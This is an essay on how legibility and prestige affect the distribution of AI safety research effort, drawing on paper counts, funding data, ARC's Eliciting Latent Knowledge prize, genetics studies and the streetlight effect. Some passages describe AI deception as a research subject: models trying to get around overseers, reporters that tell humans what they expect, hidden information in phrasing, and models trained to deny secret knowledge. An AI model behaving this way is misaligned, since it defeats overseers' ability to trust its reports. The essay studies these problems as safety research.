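# How legibility and prestige affect the amount of research on AI safety

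## The field of AI safety and who decides what gets studied

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems doing what people intend, and to limit the damage when they do not. The modern field began about 25 years ago, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For most of that time, academics dismissed it as fringe, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Governments now hold meetings about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed one such meeting in Singapore, describes technical safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides this research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that do what their designers specified, controlling those systems once they are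 in use, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway.

AI safety research includes the following five areas. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, which computes its answers using billions of numbers that no person chose. Alignment training changes a model's behaviour through further training, for example so that it stops agreeing with users who are wrong. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work people can no longer check themselves, such as a program millions of lines long. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Agent foundations is the most abstract of the five. It is a mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, developed mostly without reference to any existing model.

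These problems get unequal attention. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), and classified 2,328 as AI safety. Of these, 657 concern interpretability, 457 alignment training, 164 scalable oversight, 55 dangerous-capability evaluations and 27 agent foundations. Interpretability may deserve 24 times as many papers as agent foundations, but nobody decided on that ratio. It resulted from thousands of separate choices by people who mostly weren't thinking about how research should be divided among these problems.

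### Who makes the choices

Researchers usually make the first choice about what to study, and they pick projects they can imagine finishing. A student's choice also depends on a supervisor, who has his own needs and can guide only work he understands. In a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave this account of why some academics had taken up one branch of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

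Conference reviewers judge finished work, but they also influence which projects researchers start. The three conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions, so a researcher who needs publications has good reason to consider beforehand what reviewers are likely to accept. Companies influence their own staff in a similar way. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts before release, and said that people hesitated to begin projects they did not expect to be approved. This is one anonymous account, and other companies may be less strict, but any review before publication gives staff a reason to consider in advance what will be approved.

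Grant-makers can act earlier than anyone else. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page about a training placement with the field's largest funder, divides the job into two parts. In passive grant-making, an officer processes the proposals that arrive. In active grant-making, the officer writes up a possible area of work, covering its importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress an added unit of work would make), then pitches it to people who might do the work. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

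### Two systems of research

These people work in two overlapping systems that reward them differently. The older one is the university, where a researcher writes a paper, unpaid reviewers judge it, and the papers that pass earn her a degree, a post and further grants. This system rewards work that strangers in the wider discipline will recognise as sound and new, and it leaves her fairly free to choose her subject. But universities are short of money and computing power. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Academic publishing is also slow for this field. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and language models change a good deal in that time.

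The parallel system consists of AI companies, non-profit laboratories, fellowships and web forums. The companies offer high pay and, for some of their staff, access to the strongest models. They reward work that they can use or are willing to publish. Non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests what leading models can do, put more weight on speed and need donors who share their view of what matters. Fellowships bring in newcomers. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors and, according to Transformer, is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

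Much of the discussion takes place on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where a good post can draw detailed replies within days. A writer's standing there depends on the other members. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment sufficient. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once collected the reasons researchers in this community gave him for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

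Roughly three in four safety papers at these conferences came from people with no visible tie to the parallel system of dedicated safety organisations, fellowships and funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of these groups and could verify a link in about 600. The search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to change this result much. The two systems also share staff and money. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 of the papers, often with university colleagues in the lead, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, is thanked in 120.

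That funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, most of it from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, an article on the technology news site TNW. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, projects that Coefficient will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, comes next with an expected $250 million, followed by Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, with $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn started, is listed at $64 million, and Schmidt Sciences, which mostly supports academics, at $20 million. Many of these figures are best guesses,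 and some money is counted twice. Taken at face value, they put Coefficient's share at a little over half of all the giving in the digest. The true concentration is probably higher, since Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year.

A non-profit can have several donors and still depend on a small group of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main backers of FAR.AI, a research laboratory. Transformer, the source of much of what is known about working in the field, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

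Public funding is smaller. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million in funding, part of it from companies and charities.

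### How to measure research effort

From here on, "research effort" means the work that goes into a problem in a given period. Four common ways of counting it can give very different results.

The most natural unit for measuring the field is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working time. The total can be estimated by listing the organisations in the field and estimating how many people at each work on safety. By this count, technical AI safety had about 600 FTEs in 2025, with another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The method is more likely to count people whose employer has "AI safety" in its description. It misses a professor who spends half her week on the same problems but calls herself a language-model researcher, and it may include the whole staff of a broad institute for technology and society when only a quarter of them work on safety.

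Papers are easier to count if one can say which are about safety, but there is no agreed definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, had to write its own. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as any research directly aimed at making AI systems do their job in the real world with few bad side effects, which includes work on explainability, robustness and undesired bias. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted only work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and put bias under ethics. They used this narrow definition deliberately, since they argue that it now governs the field and leaves out racial harm. *Brainrot* (2026) has a third, looser count. ETO's *AI safety* gives the totals under ETO's definition.

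| Count | Where the papers come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 744 in 2025 (6.1% of accepted papers) |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and ethics | 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) |
| *Brainrot* | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the main language-processing venues | Over 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%) |
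| ETO | English-language AI articles of all kinds | 11,829 with a US author, 2019–2024 (21% of the world total) |

The last row implies a world total of some 56,000 articles in six years, while the narrow count for the same years, at three conferences, is 585. Much of that gap exists because the counts cover different venues. But the second and third rows cover similar venues and still differ by more than half, so the number of AI safety papers also depends on how AI safety is defined.

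Conference counts also miss much of the field's work, which appears only in preprints, company reports and forum posts. The clearest example is AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its overseers. Only nine of the 2,328 conference papers are about control, but it looks like one of the field's larger investments. Coefficient Giving's officers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where control is a speciality.

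Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much research gets done. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building (work to enlarge the field, such as fellowships and workshops) at $351 million. Manifund gets $409 million for the same year by adding up two of Coefficient's funds from the public grants database. The two totals use different categories, and the database is incomplete. It omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution. Charitable totals also exclude what AI companies pay their own safety teams. The amount of work a dollar buys can change too. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and for salaries that can compete for top talent, so spending could double while the number of people working grows by much less.

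The newest measure of the amount of research is the labour of AI systems. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked for a combined 800 hours on a small-scale stand-in for scalable oversight, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. They cost about $22 an hour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a cost of about $4 an hour for its agents, not counting the chips they used to train models, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers.

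Those hours are not interchangeable with human ones. Both teams chose problems with a numerical score that the agents could try to raise, and Anthropic warns that most alignment problems are much harder to score. Its agents closed almost the whole performance gap on small models, but their best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Adding AI hours to human hours would show an enormous increase in effort on some problems, and it would be hard to tell how much of the increase was real. Headcounts, on the other hand, may come to understate the effort. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a research programme in which people hand over a larger share of the work with each generation of models, so the effort could grow while the staff stayed the same size.

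### Levels, growth and the question

The level of effort on a problem differs from its growth rate, whatever the unit. A topic that goes from 10 researchers to 20 has doubled, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,100 has grown by only a tenth but gained ten times as many people. A topic's paper count can also grow quickly while its share of all papers changes little. Silva and Oduro found 318 papers on AI ethics in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, but the ten conferences almost tripled in size over that period, and ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total throughout.

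The number of researchers working on a problem and changes in that number call for different explanations. A lasting feature of the problem, such as being cheap to work on, can explain why it has more researchers than a related problem, but is less able to explain why the number rose sharply in a particular year. Explaining the rise means looking for something that changed, possibly several years earlier, since students take time to train.

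The obvious thing to look for is a change in importance. If a problem comes to matter more, more people should work on it, and there would be little to explain. In AI safety this is hard to set aside. AI systems became far more capable in the same years in which the field grew, from a handful of conference papers a year to around a thousand, and Coefficient Giving names the prospect of transformative AI within a few years as the first reason for its own increase in spending. Comparisons between problems at a single moment are somewhat cleaner. Stronger models made the whole subject more urgent, and yet interpretability has hundreds of papers and agent foundations a few dozen. (One could reply that language models made agent foundations less relevant. Its defenders would disagree.)

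Research effort on a problem can increase even when the problem's importance has not changed. Money and computing power are part of any explanation, but legibility and prestige may also contribute by affecting how the problem looks to the people choosing what to study. Legibility is how easily a given audience can understand a problem, see why it matters and judge whether work on it has succeeded. Prestige is the standing that researchers gain among their peers from being associated with the problem.

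## What makes a research problem legible, and how that draws work to it

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" its present meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about how governments come to understand the societies they rule. Officials in the capital could understand little about a village where people had no fixed surnames and the right to use a field changed with the season. States therefore introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, which let officials understand a village without visiting it. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because they could count such trees and forecast the timber. The first planting grew well, but the second did much worse, partly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

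The villagers had understood their own fields well. Legibility in Scott's sense is always relative to an audience, and making something easier for one audience to read does not necessarily make it better.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the computer scientist Wei Dai calls an AI safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable, and illegible if they find it obscure or tend to overlook it. Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree. Dai's main argument is about when companies release AI systems, but the post also says that problems illegible to leaders and policymakers are more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, "and hence neglected". Dai gives no evidence for this claim, but it is plausible, and studies of other sciences offer some ways to test it.

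A problem can be legible to one of these audiences and not to another. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists problems that still need explaining to AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers, their advisers and the general public. Dai had earlier listed alignment problems for philosophers, and one philosopher replied that the problems were important but that there was "not much of an appetite among AI researchers for this kind of work". The problems were legible to him, but apparently not to the people who would have to hire him.

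### The four parts of legibility

A problem is legible to a group of researchers to the extent that it is stated in their vocabulary, they can see why it matters and where to start, and they agree on how to test for success. Many problems meet only some of these conditions.

The research agenda of the British government's Alignment Project is a good example of describing problems in an audience's own vocabulary. For learning theorists, who study mathematically when a program can learn from examples, AISI describes several alignment worries as ways an algorithm can fail when its setting changes, such as when the inputs shift or an adversary supplies the worst possible prompt. Learning theorists have studied shifting inputs and adversaries for decades, so they can understand these problems without first taking a view on AI risk.

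People can understand a clearly worded problem without seeing why they should care about it. For example, Dai lists the danger that AI might give people power over future space colonies, and that this power might corrupt their values. A civil servant can easily understand that sentence and still not see why the problem is relevant to her job.

A single research programme can show why it matters that a problem has a place to start and a test of success. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical group in Berkeley, wants to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic by analysing the network's internal computation, instead of running it many times and counting. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes several problems within this plan. The most legible is to build such an estimator for one type of network at a time. A mathematician can start by swapping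 in whatever objects she already knows well. She also has a clear test, since her estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. The ARC researcher who wrote the post calls this work "great for parcelling out to academics in different communities".

The other problems in the plan are harder to delegate. Until recently, ARC did not know how to approach estimating a network's behaviour on real data, such as the questions people send to a chatbot. That problem is now a list of bounded technical questions, but they still require too much background for an outsider. The author thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what an AI system should be aligned to. Useful work on it requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of the wider field, and few people have both. ARC would also like to detect when a model produces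 good results for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet stated this goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

Effort within ARC therefore follows legibility fairly closely. This is partly because ARC cannot test ideas about what to align a system to until it has built its estimators. A lack of concern does not explain the pattern, since ARC's staff do not doubt that the neglected questions matter.

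### How legibility differs from tractability, importance and popularity

A problem's tractability depends on how much progress more work on it would make, while its legibility depends only on what an audience can see. The two often go together, because a visible first step is some evidence that more work would make progress. But a problem can have one without the other. The clearest example is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

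Mathematicians can state P versus NP in a line. They can see why it matters, since much of modern cryptography would fail if P equaled NP and a proof gave a practical algorithm. They also agree that success means a correct proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for one since 2000. The problem is still open, and researchers have no good place to start. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that a large family of standard methods could not settle it, and later researchers found further obstacles. Amateurs keep trying, and the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of more than a hundred claimed proofs. Most professionals work on smaller, related questions because they understand the problem well enough to see how hard it is.

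Legibility also differs from importance, though the two may be related. One commenter on Dai's post suggested that legibility "actually correlates pretty well with real-world importance", in which case a campaign for illegible problems would draw scarce talent into "fruitless navel-gazing". He was unsure, and asked for examples. The worry is reasonable, because people who find a problem important have a reason to explain it well, so important problems should on average become more legible. The genetics research discussed below gives a rough estimate of how strong the relationship is in one science.

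Legibility is supposed to explain a problem's popularity, meaning the number of people who work on it, so popularity cannot be used to measure legibility. If interpretability counts as legible because hundreds of papers deal with it, then its legibility cannot explain why it has so many papers. One has to judge the four parts of legibility separately, ideally before researchers take up the problem.

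The legibility of agent foundations depends heavily on the reader. A mathematician can follow the definitions and theorems and check the proofs, but a reviewer at a machine-learning conference often looks for an experiment and a comparison with earlier methods, and may find neither. This may be one reason the leading conferences publish so few papers on it, but without submission figures, it is impossible to tell whether reviewers rejected such papers or researchers never submitted them. Newcomers notice a similar difference between theoretical and experimental work. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit, contrasts ARC's reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract" with interpretability, which seemed "more concrete and approachable".

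### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

ARC made a serious attempt to make an abstract problem, Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), legible by explaining it with a story. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show next. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still on its pedestal. A person watching the video sees nothing wrong. The AI system may have predicted the theft, and the problem is to train it to answer honestly when somebody asks whether the diamond is still there.

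The difficulty is that developers can reward only the answers they can check. Suppose they add a "reporter", a component that reads the AI system's internal state and answers questions about it. One possible reporter, the direct translator, gives the answer that the system's internal model supports. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. Both score perfectly on every case the developers understand. They differ only when the camera has misled the developers, which is when an honest answer matters. If simulating a person takes less computation than translating the system's knowledge, training may well produce the simulator.

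In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* set an unusually clear standard for such an open problem. ARC had published a list of counterexamples, each describing a situation in which existing training methods would fail. A proposal earned $5,000 if it handled all of them, so that ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. An original and promising proposal could earn $50,000. ARC also supplied a template, offered feedback on rough outlines, and told people to ask "dumb questions".

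The first round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end there were 197 proposals, and the center awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A capable newcomer needed little time to enter. One person who was not eligible for a prize spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem and produced proposals that would have earned $15,000.

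The earlier AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2019 rewarded good work on alignment in general. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong's page on the prize. A single well-specified problem thus attracted about twice as many entries in two months as an open invitation had in four rounds. But this comparison is suggestive at best, because the field was larger by 2022 and the organisers of the earlier prize thought that its lack of prestige and the time it took to run had held it back.

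The contest produced many proposals but no solution. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers varied with the state of the world, since a direct translator would report the theft and a human simulator would not. ARC replied that a simulator could vary its answers at random. Others wanted to reward a reporter if another AI system could use its answers. ARC pointed out that the reporter could then hide useful information in the phrasing and still give false answers. A third group wanted to penalise reporters whose answers changed abruptly when the predictor's internal state changed slightly. That fails if a tiny internal change can represent a large change in the world, just as adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

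Most of the 197 entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. All the entrants had read the same report and started from the same examples, so many of them took the same first steps, and the contest produced far fewer than 197 separate ideas. Clear starting points draw people to a problem, but they also lead them to similar approaches.

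ARC's researchers were still hopeful afterwards. Mark Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three, and expected within a year either real progress or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. ARC later moved to the broader programme of estimating what neural networks will do from their internal computation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and now runs it again, gives that programme about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, but argues that success would be worth a great deal. He also thinks that safety researchers undervalue this kind of work. One mathematical treatment of ELK has shown that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is perfect.

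Other researchers took up versions of the problem they could test. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* introduces one such effort and says that ELK "seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment". *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews several more. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models internally represent the truth accurately even when their answers are unreliable. Mallen and Belrose (2024) then used simple classifiers that read models' internal activity to recover correct answers from models that were giving wrong ones.

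Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, went further and built a public benchmark. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but would not admit to knowing the user's sex. The researchers measured how often various techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. The techniques that did best across the three settings involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

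This benchmark has every part of legibility, including the one ELK most lacked, a way to tell whether a solution works. In its ELK contest, ARC could establish that a proposal survived the known counterexamples, but not that it would work. Cywiński and colleagues can measure exactly how often an auditor succeeds because they planted the secrets and know the right answers. In the hardest version of ELK, no person knows the right answer, though the model contains it. Work on the benchmark may well help with that harder problem, but a better score is not enough to show that it has.

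### How legibility brings researchers to a problem

By a common account, academics choose work that is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable. In a discussion of AI safety in the early 2020s, one person applied this list and thought that importance and interest were the smallest obstacles. The main obstacle, in their view, was that outsiders could not easily judge the quality of the work. In much of machine learning, a reviewer could check whether a method beat the previous best score. AI safety had no public benchmark that people trusted, so a trusted expert had to think hard about each paper. That made safety research harder to do, publish and fund.

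Legibility draws work to a problem first by reducing the time needed to start on it. A researcher has to understand a problem before she can get a result, and she gets no reward for the time this takes. She needs less time if the problem is stated in her own vocabulary. An ELK entrant needed a few days, whereas someone who wants to work on what ARC's systems should be aligned to must first master two bodies of knowledge. Many people will try a problem that takes a few days to understand, but few can spend a year preparing for one that may not suit them.

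Students have to finish before their funding ends, so their supervisors look for problems that can be split into smaller projects. Research on ARC's estimators can be split this way. One person can extend the existing method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while another tries it on systems from condensed matter physics. Each result would count as a contribution even if the wider plan failed. A student who spent the same time looking for the right definition of "a good result reached for a bad reason" might end up with nothing an examiner could assess.

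A shared benchmark makes it easier for reviewers to compare finished work. If two papers propose different ways of extracting a model's secret and both use Cywiński and colleagues' benchmark, a reviewer can see which did better without accepting either paper's claims about AI risk. Rival definitions of an agent are harder to compare, because the reviewer has to decide which is more fruitful, and competent reviewers may disagree. An author who expects such disagreement will often choose a subject on which reviewers are more likely to agree.

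Funders face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, then invited 101 full applications and funded 60. An applicant who knows where to start on a problem can demonstrate feasibility in a paragraph, but it is harder to make the case for funding to find out whether there is a place to start, however important the question. ARC ran into the same difficulty, and its planned replies to people who submitted rough outlines included "We aren't easily able to understand this proposal at all."

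Students, reviewers and funders all have sensible reasons to prefer work they can judge, even if they don't believe it addresses the most important problem. The student wants to graduate, the reviewer wants to be fair, and the funder wants to be able to defend the funding decision. Together, these preferences can move a lot of effort toward legible problems.

### Evidence from grant applications

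Interdisciplinary proposals offer a test of part of this account, because they are harder for a specialist in any one field to read. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 field-of-research codes and state what share of the project belonged to each code they chose. Bromham and colleagues turned these choices into an interdisciplinarity score from 0 to 1, using a method biologists use to measure species diversity. The score is higher when a project's fields are more distantly related, as biology and art are compared with biochemistry and genetics, and when the project is split more evenly between them.

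Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded. In the fitted equation, the log odds of funding are −1.355 − 0.403 × the score, so a proposal within a single field had about a 20.5 per cent chance of success and one with the maximum score about 14.7 per cent. The relationship held when Bromham and colleagues controlled for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. It also appeared in nearly all fields, so collaboration between people from well-funded and poorly funded subjects does not fully explain it.

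The lower funding rate for interdisciplinary proposals bears on two parts of legibility, the vocabulary and the test of success. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, argues that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project intends to combine several. If so, some good proposals fail because the panel cannot assess them. But the funding rate would also be lower if interdisciplinary projects were worse value. Collaborators from distant fields have to spend time developing a shared language, and Bromham and colleagues accept that the average quality of their proposals may differ. Distinguishing low legibility from low tractability would require knowing what the rejected projects would have achieved, and the data contain only the panels' decisions.

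### Evidence from genetics

Geneticists can compare research problems more easily, because human genes form a nearly complete list of things to study. About 19,000 human genes code for proteins, and most research concentrates on roughly 2,000 of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tested whether a gene's physical, chemical and biological properties alone could predict its popularity. Using 430 such properties for 12,948 genes, they trained a statistical model on 90 per cent of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on the remaining 10 per cent. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, where 1 would mean the genes were ranked in exactly the right order.

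Most of the predictive power came from fifteen properties, including how much of the gene's product is present in various tissues, how long the gene is, and whether its protein repels water. Most of these have little to do with disease itself, but they affected how easily biologists could detect and handle the gene's product with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. The genes that biologists found early still receive more study. The 16 per cent of genes that had been written about by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

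The study also found that the most studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of biological importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damaging mutations, but receive about 13 times as much attention. This gives some support to the commenter who suspected a correlation between legibility and importance, since biologists are clearly not choosing at random. Nobody knows what the right ratio would be, and a gene that is three times as likely to matter might deserve more than three times the attention. But having a place to start also predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health better than a gene's known links to disease did. The physical properties, together with early research on related genes, predicted spending with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 facts about the genes' links to disease raised it only to 0.73,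 and those facts alone gave 0.43.

However, an abundant protein was both more legible and more tractable for a biologist in 1985. She could see how to begin, and she would have learned more per month of work. So we can't conclude from the 15 properties alone that legibility had an effect. The 27 per cent of genes that had never been the subject of a full paper are better evidence. For 83 per cent of these, Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that pointed to possible experiments, and for a quarter of them, at least three different kinds. The old technical obstacle had apparently gone, but the genes were still unstudied. For example, the gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody had followed this up until shortly before the study.

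Having data on a possible experiment does not guarantee that the experiment would teach anyone much, so tractability may still explain some of the neglect. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a later study by Richardson and colleagues, attributes the concentration on familiar genes to past research patterns "rather than present-day experimental possibilities". It finds that unfamiliar genes drop out between genome-wide experiments and the reporting of their results. By then researchers have already tested them, so the cost of the first experiment cannot be what puts researchers off. About 44 per cent of the genes associated with Alzheimer's disease have never appeared in the title or summary of a paper, according to eLife's *Finding opportunity in understudied genes*. Researchers may regard familiar genes as less risky to study or more likely to get them into a good journal.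 They may also lack the tools for follow-up work, in which case tractability would explain part of the neglect.

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easy to see, named after an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) showed that a group of rational people can end up searching this way too.

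In one of their numerical examples, five researchers choose among five projects over two rounds, and everyone sees all the results after the first. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. Several people can work on the same project without reducing its value to any of them. If the researchers know nothing more at the start, each tries a different project and expects to earn 3.6 in the first round. The chance that at least one project turns out to be worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and if one does, all five researchers work on it in the second round. On average, each earns about 14.6 over the two rounds.

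Now suppose that a database reveals at the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who works on it for both rounds earns 12. If she explores alone instead, she expects 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, since she can return to the known project. That totals 11.4, so she and everyone else stay with the known project. They earn 12 each and never find the project worth 15. Accurate information has made the whole group worse off, because an explorer alone accepts lower expected earnings in the first round, while the others share the benefit of what she finds.

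The effect occurs only when the known project is good but not the best. Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 participants play a version of this game, with gems behind mountains in place of projects, and found the same pattern. Showing groups the location of a medium-value gem cut the share of hidden mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points, made them 56 per cent less likely to find the most valuable gem and lowered their earnings by about 5 per cent. Showing them the location of a low-value gem had no significant effect.

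Of all these results, the experiment separates legibility from tractability most cleanly, because every hidden mountain took the same effort to explore and the groups differed only in what they could see at the start. But what they saw was the exact value of one option. A researcher choosing a problem rarely knows its value so precisely, and she has a career to think about as well as a payoff. The experiment shows that visible results can narrow a search, but it doesn't measure how much they narrow it in science.

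For that, Hoelzemann and colleagues turned to research on the genetic causes of 5,519 diseases between 1980 and 2019. They graded each link between a gene and a disease as low, medium or high in value, according to the strength of the scientific evidence. They then compared diseases whose best known link in 2000 was medium with diseases where it was low. The diseases with the more promising start were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. (The paper's introduction gives larger effects, 16 points and 2.8 years, for a sample of 3,864 diseases, so the exact size is uncertain.)

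A promising early result can draw researchers to the wrong gene. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder. Researchers concentrated on that gene, and the one actually responsible was not discovered until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak links, so researchers searched more widely and had found the gene responsible by 1991.

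To check whether the diseases with a medium-value link simply had no better gene to find, Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases for which somebody had found a high-value gene by 2019. The delay remained. They also tried to rule out hidden differences between the diseases. Biologists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a counterpart, and diseases that happen to have more medium-value genes with mouse counterparts also had fewer and later breakthroughs. Mice make experiments cheaper as well as easier to plan, so this evidence mixes legibility with tractability again. But if tractability were all that mattered, cheaper experiments should have sped up discovery, and for these diseases discovery was slower.

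The effect also depended on how many scientists worked on a disease. A medium-value start reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, but made no significant difference among the quarter with the most.

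## What prestige is and how it draws researchers to a subject

Researchers leave some problems alone even when they know how to start on them. Biologists left many genes unstudied despite having data to start from, perhaps because a paper on a familiar gene does more for its author's reputation.

Prestige is standing among peers. A researcher can gain it from her subject and from the people, venues and institutions she is associated with. Her peers review her papers, write her references and sit on the committees that might hire her, so their opinion can affect her choice of subject even if she cares little for honours.

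### How prestige differs from legitimacy, money, fame and quality

A subject has legitimacy when researchers accept it as a proper thing to study, so that nobody loses standing by working on it. To have prestige, a subject must also raise the standing of the people who work on it. Geriatric medicine had legitimacy by the early 1980s, with its own journals, textbooks and professional societies. But in a survey published in 2008, Norwegian doctors and medical students ranked it near the bottom of the medical specialties for prestige. AI safety had to become legitimate before it could offer most academics any prestige.

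Money often comes with prestige, but not always. The Fields Medal pays 15,000 Canadian dollars, less than many little-known awards, but mathematicians value it above almost any other honour.

Public fame is different from prestige, and it can even lower researchers' standing. Cryonics means freezing people whom medicine can no longer save, in the hope that doctors in the far future will revive them. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes how its early advocates won a lot of media coverage, which irritated cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures. Many of them felt that cryonics had no convincing science behind it and was getting more attention than their own work.

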